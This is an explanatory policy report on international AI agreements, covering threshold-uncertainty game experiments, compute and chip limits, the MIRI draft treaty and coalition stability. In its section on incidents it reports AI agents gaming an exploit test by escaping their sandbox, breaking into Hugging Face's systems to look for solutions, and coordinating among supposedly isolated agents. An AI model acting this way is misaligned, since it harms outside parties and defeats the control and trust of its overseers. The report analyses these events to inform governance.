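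In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues first tested whether a shared danger is enough to make a group reach a target that everyone knows. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the group's target was €120. If a group missed the target, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing whatever they had kept, depending on the group.

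Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 percent risk reached the target, and the other five narrowly missed it. One group in ten succeeded at a 50 percent risk, and none did at 10 percent. The incentives explain much of this. A student who gave a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20 for certain. A student who gave nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 at a risk of 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Only the students facing the highest risk clearly gained from joint success.

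*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) then used the ten-party game to compare the two kinds of uncertainty. Players who did not know how large the loss would be cooperated about as well as those who did, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) puts the average chance of avoiding disaster in this game at 85 percent when the threshold is exactly 150, and at almost zero when players know only that it lies between 100 and 200.

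In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the threshold. The players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of individual contributions. They then made their actual contributions in a single round.

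| Threshold | Return to the giver from one more expensive unit | Results in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15.05 if pivotal, otherwise 0.05 | 8 avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 1.55 | 4 were certain to avoid it; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0.80 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0.55 | None avoided it | 46% |
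| 100 to 200 | 0.20 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

The returns in the table follow from the formula above. Cooperation broke down as the width of the threshold range rose from 10 to 20, which is on either side of the predicted limit of 15.8, even though the average threshold was always 150. Players gave more than pure self-interest would lead them to. In the widest range, most gave either nothing or all ten of their cheap units.

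The last column matters to anyone who relies on public statements. In a questionnaire after the game, players who faced little uncertainty said they had used their pledges mainly to signal what they would give, while those who faced a lot said they had used them mainly to get others to give more. A developer's announcement that it would support a pause may likewise be an attempt to influence rivals that reveals little about its own plans.

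### From students to governments and companies

The players in these games were mostly students with a few euros at stake. Their contributions added up, so a generous player could partly make up for a stingy one, whereas a single AI developer at the frontier might cross a dangerous threshold whatever the others did. The basic incentive is still similar, because a developer that takes one more step keeps the commercial gain and bears only its own share of the extra risk.

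The players also knew the odds, since the researchers told them that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Nobody knows the equivalent odds for loss of control, and it is unclear whether this makes cooperation even harder. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find that groups do better when they know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, while others find no significant effect.

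Experienced people do not always behave like students. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020), Rocha, Schill and colleagues ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers and found that those facing a threshold kept cooperating on average. Fishers make decisions about a shared resource for a living, so they may resemble officials more than undergraduates do, but in the game they could watch the stock from round to round.

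The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. This is indirect, mildly reassuring evidence that citizens can stand in for officials in such experiments. But a comparison can miss a real difference if few officials took part, and an official answering a survey is not under the pressure of a negotiation.

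That pressure may matter more than who the representative is. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) divided groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three, and one member of each country played for all three. In the first game, the researchers picked the representatives at random, and five of the 15 groups reached the target, compared with nine of 15 groups of six people who played for themselves. The difference is small, but the representatives also gave significantly less. Voters then tended to re-elect the representatives who had given least.

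In the later games, representatives who gave a fair share increasingly made up for the selfish ones. They did so fully in 10 of the 15 groups by the third game, up from 4 in the first. Governments may learn in the same way, but only if they survive the first failure.

The direction of the laboratory results probably carries over to AI, but the exact numbers do not, so drafters should not conclude that parties need to know a danger's trigger point to within 10 percent. They should still expect parties who agree that a danger is grave to show little restraint while its trigger point remains very uncertain, unless something other than the danger itself makes restraint worthwhile for each of them.

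### Making the danger definite

Parties can try to find out where the danger begins, or they can set their own threshold and attach consequences to crossing it. A *joint scientific assessment* mainly helps with the first. The main one for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the advisory panel for its first full edition, published in January 2025, included nominees from the United States and China. The report gives rival governments a common account of the evidence. However, the first edition found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Describing that disagreement helps negotiators but does not narrow the range of estimates.

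A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in a model at which its developer must take steps that would otherwise be optional, such as adding safeguards or stopping training. An example is the ability to guide someone without scientific training through making a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless reduced. A threshold has to be the same for everyone to serve as a point of agreement, but each company was to set its own, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

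Agreeing on a line gives the parties a clear definition of a violation, to which they can attach a penalty, but it does not change where the real danger begins. In the ten-party example with a range of 100 to 200, the parties might agree that each will give all 20 units. A party that held back one unit would still save 1 and lose only 0.20, so any penalty above 0.80 per missing unit would make each party comply. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same conclusion for climate policy and point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside it.

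By the same arithmetic, research is worth paying for even if it cannot settle the question. Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 would raise the return on an expensive unit from 0.20 to 0.80. This alone would not change the outcome, since a unit still costs 1, and in the laboratory every group with that range failed. But the penalty needed would fall from 0.80 to 0.20, so parties that can impose only weak penalties could then have an agreement that works.

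*Shared tests* are necessary because a threshold defined only in words leaves room for dispute. Two laboratories can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one gives it better tools or more attempts at each task. A common test would specify the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the score that crosses the threshold. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected between Washington and Beijing would be a start, but two governments can use identical methods and still disagree about which result should stop a release. A test also needs a margin for error, because a developer can argue that a score just above the threshold is a false alarm, and its rivals can suspect that a score just below it missed a real danger.

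*Agreed warning signs* are events that parties accept in advance as evidence that danger is close. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning can help a group that starts out deeply uncertain about the threshold. They had 240 people from an Australian university play a version of the €40 game in groups of six, using dollars. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

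| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

The wider warning had no measurable effect. The narrower one significantly increased giving in the second half, but with ten groups in each version, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower warning gave the $132 that would have removed the risk entirely. Most proposed to give about $120 in total, the middle of the new range, although another $2 per person would have brought them to $132.

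Players had no grounds to dispute these warnings, because the researchers running the game had set the threshold themselves. Warnings about AI will lack that advantage, since a party that doesn't want to stop can always argue that an event means something else. Parties can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what an event will mean, while nobody knows whose model will cause it.

Hurlstone and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that suggest ways to help groups cooperate. In one, an intermediate target halfway through the game made groups modestly more likely to reach the final one. In the other, players who began on unequal terms did much better when they could announce how much they intended to give. Both experiments used a threshold that everyone knew, so they support a series of smaller capability thresholds, with talks at each, only if the parties have already agreed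 on the final threshold.

### Whether incidents do the work

Many people expect a frightening event to persuade parties to act when argument cannot. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that military AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of what a non-catastrophic incident can do.

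OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the conclusions of Hugging Face's investigators. An agent appears to have inferred that the platform might hold solutions to the test and looked for them instead of doing the task. It escaped OpenAI's sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a test away from real systems) and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The only customer content it reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

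METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the 700 or so attackers were among about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had found a way to exchange messages. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the activity logs were incomplete and that it had used other AI agents to help examine them.

The effect on OpenAI's own conduct is the easiest to trace. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI published on August 26, 2026, describes the company's findings and its steps to improve security, monitoring and alignment. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", IBTimes UK reports, and said it was isolating its sandboxes better and restricting their internet access. The link between the incident and the response is explicit, but it comes from the company whose agents were responsible.

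How well the response worked is in dispute. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents, not all of them successful attacks. The complaint says that on September 20, after the first security improvements, another agent escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but training continued for two hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, a serious warning and a public promise to improve did not prevent another escape two months later, even at the company with the most reason to act.

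The evidence is weaker for other parties. American developers signed the White House accord in September, after the breach, but this timing does not show that the breach persuaded them. Their models were also improving over those months, and they were already worried about using AI to build its successors. Better evidence would be a government or developer that dropped an existing plan and cited the breach as its reason, or negotiating records in which a party changed its position because of it. California's lawsuit partly meets this standard because the complaint relies on the breach, but it is one state acting against one company and creates no joint commitment.

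The incident also did not produce a shared view of the danger. According to Exame, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero" on November 4 and argued that open models were part of the answer to AI's risks. He runs a platform for open models, so he has a commercial interest in that answer, but his position is consistent with the facts of the breach. The breach showed that agents could escape and work together sooner than many people had expected, but left open how much more capable they would have to become before nobody could stop them. People can therefore read it as proof either that this threshold is near or that companies can contain such failures.

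An incident is more useful if the parties have agreed beforehand how they will respond to it. They might, for example, define a warning sign as any case in which an agent reaches an outside system its developer had barred it from. The developer would then have to suspend similar tests until independent evaluators had explained the cause. The July breach and the alleged escape in September would both have met this definition. Delangue and a developer who fears extinction could both accept the rule, because it does not require them to agree on how close a catastrophe is. Its main weakness is that it penalises developers who look for escapes and report them, so it would also need a duty to notify others of incidents.

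### The charge of false precision

An agreed threshold can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009, for example, presented a 2°C limit on warming as "the scientific view", but Hurlstone and colleagues write that science has never established 2°C as the point where dangerous change begins. Within a year, negotiators were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement later mentioned both limits. A capability threshold for AI would rest on less evidence, since nobody has observed a loss of control on the scale people fear.

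The objection matters in practice because a threshold that depends on scientific authority loses support when the science changes, and parties that never wanted it can then abandon it. A threshold can also make everything below it seem safe. The groups that aimed for the middle of a known range accepted an even chance of disaster in their own proposals, and people might treat a capability threshold set at experts' best guess the same way.

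But waiting for good evidence before setting a line would probably be worse. Earlier experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review found that people cooperate less when a threshold is uncertain than when it is certain, but more than when there is no threshold. An arbitrary line can also work if violations have consequences. A speed limit of 50 is useful even though a car doing 51 is hardly more dangerous, because drivers and police can both tell when someone has broken it.

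Parties can therefore avoid false precision by describing the threshold as a decision, putting it at the cautious end of the plausible range, and setting a date to review it. In the ten-party example, every unit up to 200 is worth more to the group than it costs, so 200 is the right target even though the expected threshold is 150. For AI, caution means a lower limit on capability, which will be the hardest part to agree on. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the safe limit for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere lies between 350 and 550 parts per million. The world had already passed the cautious end of that range when they wrote. Some parties will say that today's AI models have also passed the cautious limit. A threshold that existing models exceed would require developers to withdraw products, which is much more to ask than a promise about the next model.

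## Deciding what to limit

A limit on capability would address the parties' fears most directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By the time a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer can already run or copy it, and thieves could steal it. Parties that want to prevent a dangerous model from being built need to limit something they can observe earlier, even though it will be a less accurate measure of the danger.

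### The candidates

The table compares six things an agreement could limit. The ratings are rough judgements. "Speed of obsolescence" means how quickly technical progress would weaken a limit if nobody revised it.

| What to limit | Closeness to the danger | Visibility to outsiders | Military or commercial cost | Speed of obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Medium, with access to data centres | High at the frontier, low elsewhere | Fast |
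| Chips and data centres | Low | High for large sites, low for small ones | High, because armies and businesses share the hardware | Medium |
| Automated AI research | High for loss of control | Low | Very high for leading developers | Medium |
| Release of models | High for misuse, low for accidents inside a company | High | Mainly commercial | Medium |
| Particular uses | High for the use in question | High for public products, low for military systems | Low if the use is narrow | Slow, though new uses appear |
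| Internal safety procedures | Indirect | Low without auditors | Low for large firms, higher for small ones | Medium |

Training compute is an attractive thing to limit because developers have to plan it in advance. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, but Trump later revoked the order. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues against relying on compute because other factors also affect what a model can do, and capability is only one of the things that make a model risky. Cohere is itself an AI developer, but its point is hard to dispute. Even *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which uses compute thresholds as its main example, says the size of a training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk.

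Limiting chips addresses the danger less directly, since the same chips can run a translation service, but chips are much easier for outsiders to observe. A few companies make the advanced chips, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let developers train one model across several sites.

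A limit on automated AI research would address loss of control most directly. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop its successors is one such limit, and outsiders would need access to the company's internal systems to check it. A model writing code for an AI experiment looks much like a model writing code for a bank, so inspectors would have to know what every copy was doing.

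Limits on release are easy to check, but they don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. They would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, for example, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

Internal procedures usually combine tests with rules for what to do when a model fails them. The rules can refer to capability thresholds or to risk thresholds, which specify an unacceptable level of harm. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk thresholds as potentially the more direct basis for decisions, but far harder to set because there is so little historical data.

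Parties can set more than one limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports that the 166 experts surveyed generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. For instance, a compute threshold could determine which training runs inspectors examine, and a capability test could determine whether the developer may release the resulting model.

### The problem of dual use

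Almost every technology that states have tried to control also has civilian uses. Rockets can carry satellites or warheads, and reactors can supply electricity or material for bombs, yet states have agreed on limits for both. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that dual use hinders arms control because of its effect on information. An agreement has to let one side learn enough to detect cheating without revealing more than the other side can tolerate.

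How much inspectors need to see depends on how easily they can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike from a distance, inspectors have to go inside and examine the equipment closely. The more widely the technology is integrated into the country's armed forces and economy, the more they will learn that has nothing to do with the agreement.

Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely integrated and its military version is hard to distinguish from its civilian one, because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also expose too much other information. A state can tolerate either problem alone. Close inspection reveals little else when the technology exists at only a few isolated sites, and it isn't needed for a widespread technology whose military version is obvious from outside.

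A data centre training an AI model to plan cyberattacks looks from outside like one training a customer-service model, and the same building may process both medical records and military data. A promise about military use of AI, such as the Shenzhen understanding, is therefore especially hard to check.

If the parties fear loss of control, inspectors mainly need to distinguish training a large new model from running an old one, because a sufficiently capable model would be dangerous whether an army or a company trained it. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. If inspectors restrict the connections between groups of chips, the chips can still run models that answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods.

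Drafters can also require the technology they limit to be kept more separate from other technology. The START I treaty of 1991 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, which made monitoring easier. A similar rule could keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that inspectors would see less that was unrelated to their work.

### The limits in the MIRI draft treaty

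The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, thinks anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will probably cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty's 15 articles would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while leaving most existing models in use.

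The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of the developer's intent.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
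| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, and only techniques from an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. The draft would let their owners keep running them, but a separate limit on further training would prevent much improvement. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends low limits on the ground that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

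The chip rules make the training limits enforceable. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent hardware, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Someone cheating with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed, would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

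Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters on their territory and bring them under monitoring. Big data centres could stay in place under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Officials would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy them.

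The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The restrictions cover methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods designed to evade monitoring, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

### Who would run it, and why both powers must join

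An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and keep the list of approved techniques. The head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

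Scher and colleagues require both the United States and China to take part because neither could stop the race alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence. They give the two governments more power than other members partly because the two lead in AI, and partly so that few parties would have to agree to change the rules.

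Taiwan poses a difficulty because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, but Taiwan's disputed status could prevent it from signing. One proposed precedent comes from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could make a similar arrangement for chips.

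The comparison understates what Taiwan would have to accept. The council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips, so Beijing would gain a formal say over Taiwan's most important industry. Taiwan might demand security guarantees in return, and those could be harder to negotiate than the chip rules.

### Checking and enforcement in outline

A medium-sized training run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. At monitored data centres, inspectors could combine their own observations with cameras, power measurements and controls on the chips. The parties would also rely on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom they would offer asylum.

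Any party could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft would have both countries verify compliance independently and receive all the information the technical body collects. Smaller members would have less protection against cheating by either country.

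A party accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or destroy the facilities involved, including those outside the agreement. It would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. That promise would be very hard to keep if the target were in the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons.

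A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### How a fixed compute cap decays

A compute cap gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same capability from fewer operations. If algorithms become *k* times as efficient each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*k*^*t* operations after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that *k* is about 3. The table also shows a rate twice as high, assumed for comparison.

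| Years from now | Compute needed at 3× a year | Compute needed at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After three years at the lower rate, a developer would need 1/27 of the original compute. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could then do in 27 days what had taken them two years. At the higher rate, the developer would need 1/216 of the original compute, and the same chips would take about three and a half days. The training run would then fall below even the 10^22 threshold, so the developer would not have to report it.

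The threefold yearly rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The average could also rise if models take over more of the research that makes algorithms efficient. It would be unwise for an agreement to assume a constant rate.

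The parties could lower the cap each year to keep pace, but they would have to lower the chip limit too. At a rate of 3, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years and 0.2 after four. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so by the fourth year inspectors would have to monitor some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is feasible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

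This is their main argument for restricting research. If restrictions reduced the annual improvement in algorithms from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 25 years to fall by a factor of 100, instead of about four. The 1.2 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how well a research ban would work. But the calculation shows that a compute cap can last for decades only if something also slows algorithmic progress.

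The draft's voting rules make the problem worse because either power can veto a lower cap. A deadlock leaves the old cap in place, and that cap permits more capable models every year. The draft could instead schedule annual reductions that continue unless the council agrees to suspend them. Deadlock would then tighten the limit, which might encourage a reluctant member to negotiate.

### Objections to the draft

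Neither the United States nor China is close to signing an agreement like this. Scher and colleagues accept that, but believe leaders would act if they understood that the chance of human extinction might be 10 percent. MIRI adds that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and expects the two countries to begin with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel they have agreed on would be one such step. Yet the Hugging Face break-in left people as divided as before about how close the danger was, so a near miss may not be enough to create that political will.

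Another objection is that a ban on research drastically restricts intellectual freedom. The paper also treats this restriction as undesirable, but argues that capability would otherwise keep rising through better algorithms. It considers the ban practical to enforce because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers between them. However, its definition of banned research is vague. A technical committee would have to decide which work would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and a method that makes medical AI more efficient might also make general AI more efficient.

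Some people who share MIRI's fears would prefer a short pause, after which AI could do much of the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. Scher and colleagues think this might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble. A model capable of solving the problem might already be beyond control. The disagreement is over whether a model could be strong enough to help with this research and still be safe. If so, a decades-long halt would give up valuable help; otherwise, a short pause would only postpone the danger.

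Critics also fear that monitoring chips and researchers would strengthen authoritarian governments. Supporters reply that an unrestricted race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. This comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see decades of surveillance with little benefit. The argument therefore depends on the same estimate of danger that already divides the parties.

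Others worry instead that the draft is too permissive. A country that kept its chips could break the agreement and train a dangerous model before anyone stopped it, whereas a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade to rebuild. The authors chose to keep existing chips running because they expect monitoring to work and because people benefit from the chips. They concede that this may not be the best balance.

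### When a weak safety standard lowers safety

Governments that find compute limits too burdensome may prefer safety standards for particular uses, such as medical or financial products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a standard can make products less safe than they would be without regulation.

In one model, a developer builds a general AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular market. Both can invest in safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. The developer chooses its investment first, so if the law requires only the specialist to meet a standard, the developer can cut its own safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

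In a simple version of the model, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two firms split equally, and adding *x* units of safety costs a firm *x*². With no standard, each firm adds one unit, because adding further safety would cost it more than the 2 per unit it receives. The finished product has a safety level of 2.

| Standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
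|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist must reach 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With a standard of 1.8, the developer knows that the specialist will bring the product up to 1.8 whatever the developer does. The developer therefore stops investing and earns more, while safety falls from 2 to 1.8. In this example, any standard between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A standard below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing as before. A standard above 2 raises safety, but the developer still leaves nearly all the work to the specialist.

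Laufer and colleagues find that the effect can arise in many settings, provided that without regulation the developer would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit. The standard also has to be weak and apply only to the specialist. In one of their examples, with three specialists in different markets, such a standard lowered safety in two of the three. Adding a minimum standard for the developer prevented this.

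Standards that bind both firms can even make both better off, as in the last row of the table. Each firm ignores the revenue that its safety work brings to the other, so both invest too little. When the law requires both to invest more, each gains from the other's work.

The model is theoretical, and its firms care about safety only because it brings in revenue. Real developers may have other reasons to keep investing in safety, such as fear of lawsuits, a damaged reputation or a catastrophe. Still, the result is a warning for states that agree to regulate only particular uses because such limits impose little burden. They should also set a minimum safety level for the developers of the underlying models, at least as high as those developers would reach without regulation. To set it, regulators would need to see the developers' internal safety work, which is among the hardest things for outsiders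 to observe.

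## Deciding who has to join

A limit on compute, chips or releases works only if it covers everyone who could otherwise cause the danger, or if its members can stop those outside it. Drafters can start with a small pact among the leading states and developers or a wide one open to every state. Outsiders can catch up with the members of a small pact while those members hold back. A wide pact leaves fewer outsiders, but reluctant states can refuse to sign until the terms are too weak to matter.

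Economists have studied this choice mostly in environmental treaties, because no authority can force a state to help protect the climate or the ozone layer. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that agreements that have to survive without outside enforcement can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

### Why a voluntary pact stays small

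A pact is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Suppose there are ten identical states, and holding back costs a state 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is Barrett's. A state that holds back alone gets 3 − 10 = −7, so none does.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
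|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

A group of four is the smallest whose members gain, since each gets 12 − 10 = 2. The group is also stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. An outsider already gets 12 and would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out.

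Groups of five or more are unstable because each member gains by leaving. A member of a group of five gets 5, but if it leaves, it gets 12, because the other four still gain from carrying on. The gain from leaving is 7 in any group of five or more, since the leaver saves 10 and loses only the 3 that its own restraint gave it. If every state joined, each would get 20, for a total of 200, but the only stable pact yields a total of 80.

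With a hundred such states, the stable pact would still have four members and deliver only 4 percent of the possible gain. The example also doesn't determine which four states join. Each would rather stay out and get 12 than join and get 2, so all of them may wait for others to join first.

Members of a joint commitment could threaten to end their own restraint if one of them leaves. Two parties can often make that threat believable. With three or more, it may fail, according to Barrett in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, because the punishment would also hurt the remaining members, who could renegotiate instead. This is a strong argument for starting with two parties.

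In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) finds even smaller groups under different assumptions. In his model, members cut emissions further each time a country joins, which makes staying in more expensive. Ten identical countries end up in five separate pairs, and the average carbon price is one-fifth of the efficient level.

### Penalties on outsiders

If the members of the pact can penalise every outsider, any penalty above 7 makes joining worthwhile, because staying out of a working pact is otherwise worth 7 more than joining it. With a penalty of 8, a state facing four members gets 12 − 8 = 4 by staying out and 5 by joining. Once all ten are in, a state that left would get 27 − 8 = 19 instead of 20. Everyone therefore joins, and no penalty is imposed.

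In practice, a club's power to penalise usually grows with its membership. If each member can impose a penalty of only 1 on an outsider, four members can impose 4, which is too little. The club would need eight members before the remaining states wanted to join, and it would have to recruit those eight in some other way. If each member can impose 2, the original four are enough. A club whose members trade little of what the hold-out needs must therefore be large before it can impose a penalty big enough to make the hold-out join.

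A penalty that is too weak for a demanding pact can still support a milder one. If each state promises only half as much restraint, the costs and benefits halve, and the gain from leaving falls to 3.5. A penalty just above 3.5 then keeps all ten states in. Together they gain 100, more than the 80 gained when four states hold back fully. Barrett favours this kind of "broad but shallow" treaty for climate change, where the total cost of cutting emissions falls as more countries take part. Such a treaty suits AI less well if the danger depends on the most advanced model. Ten developers who all slow down by half still reach a dangerous capability, but later, and the delay helps only if people use the extra time for safety work.

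Nordhaus would build penalties into a climate club. Members would keep a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton, and put a uniform tariff of perhaps 2 percent on all imports from nonmembers. He calculates that if every other region joined, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out. Unlike most sanctions, these tariffs would benefit the countries that impose them, according to his model. His proposal relies on changes to trade law that would forbid nonmembers to retaliate. The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a rule if they are paying the tariff.

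The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited its sanctions to trade connected with ozone depletion. *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to stop importing a first list of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members also had to discourage the export of technology for producing the chemicals. But a non-member could keep trading if it submitted data and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits.

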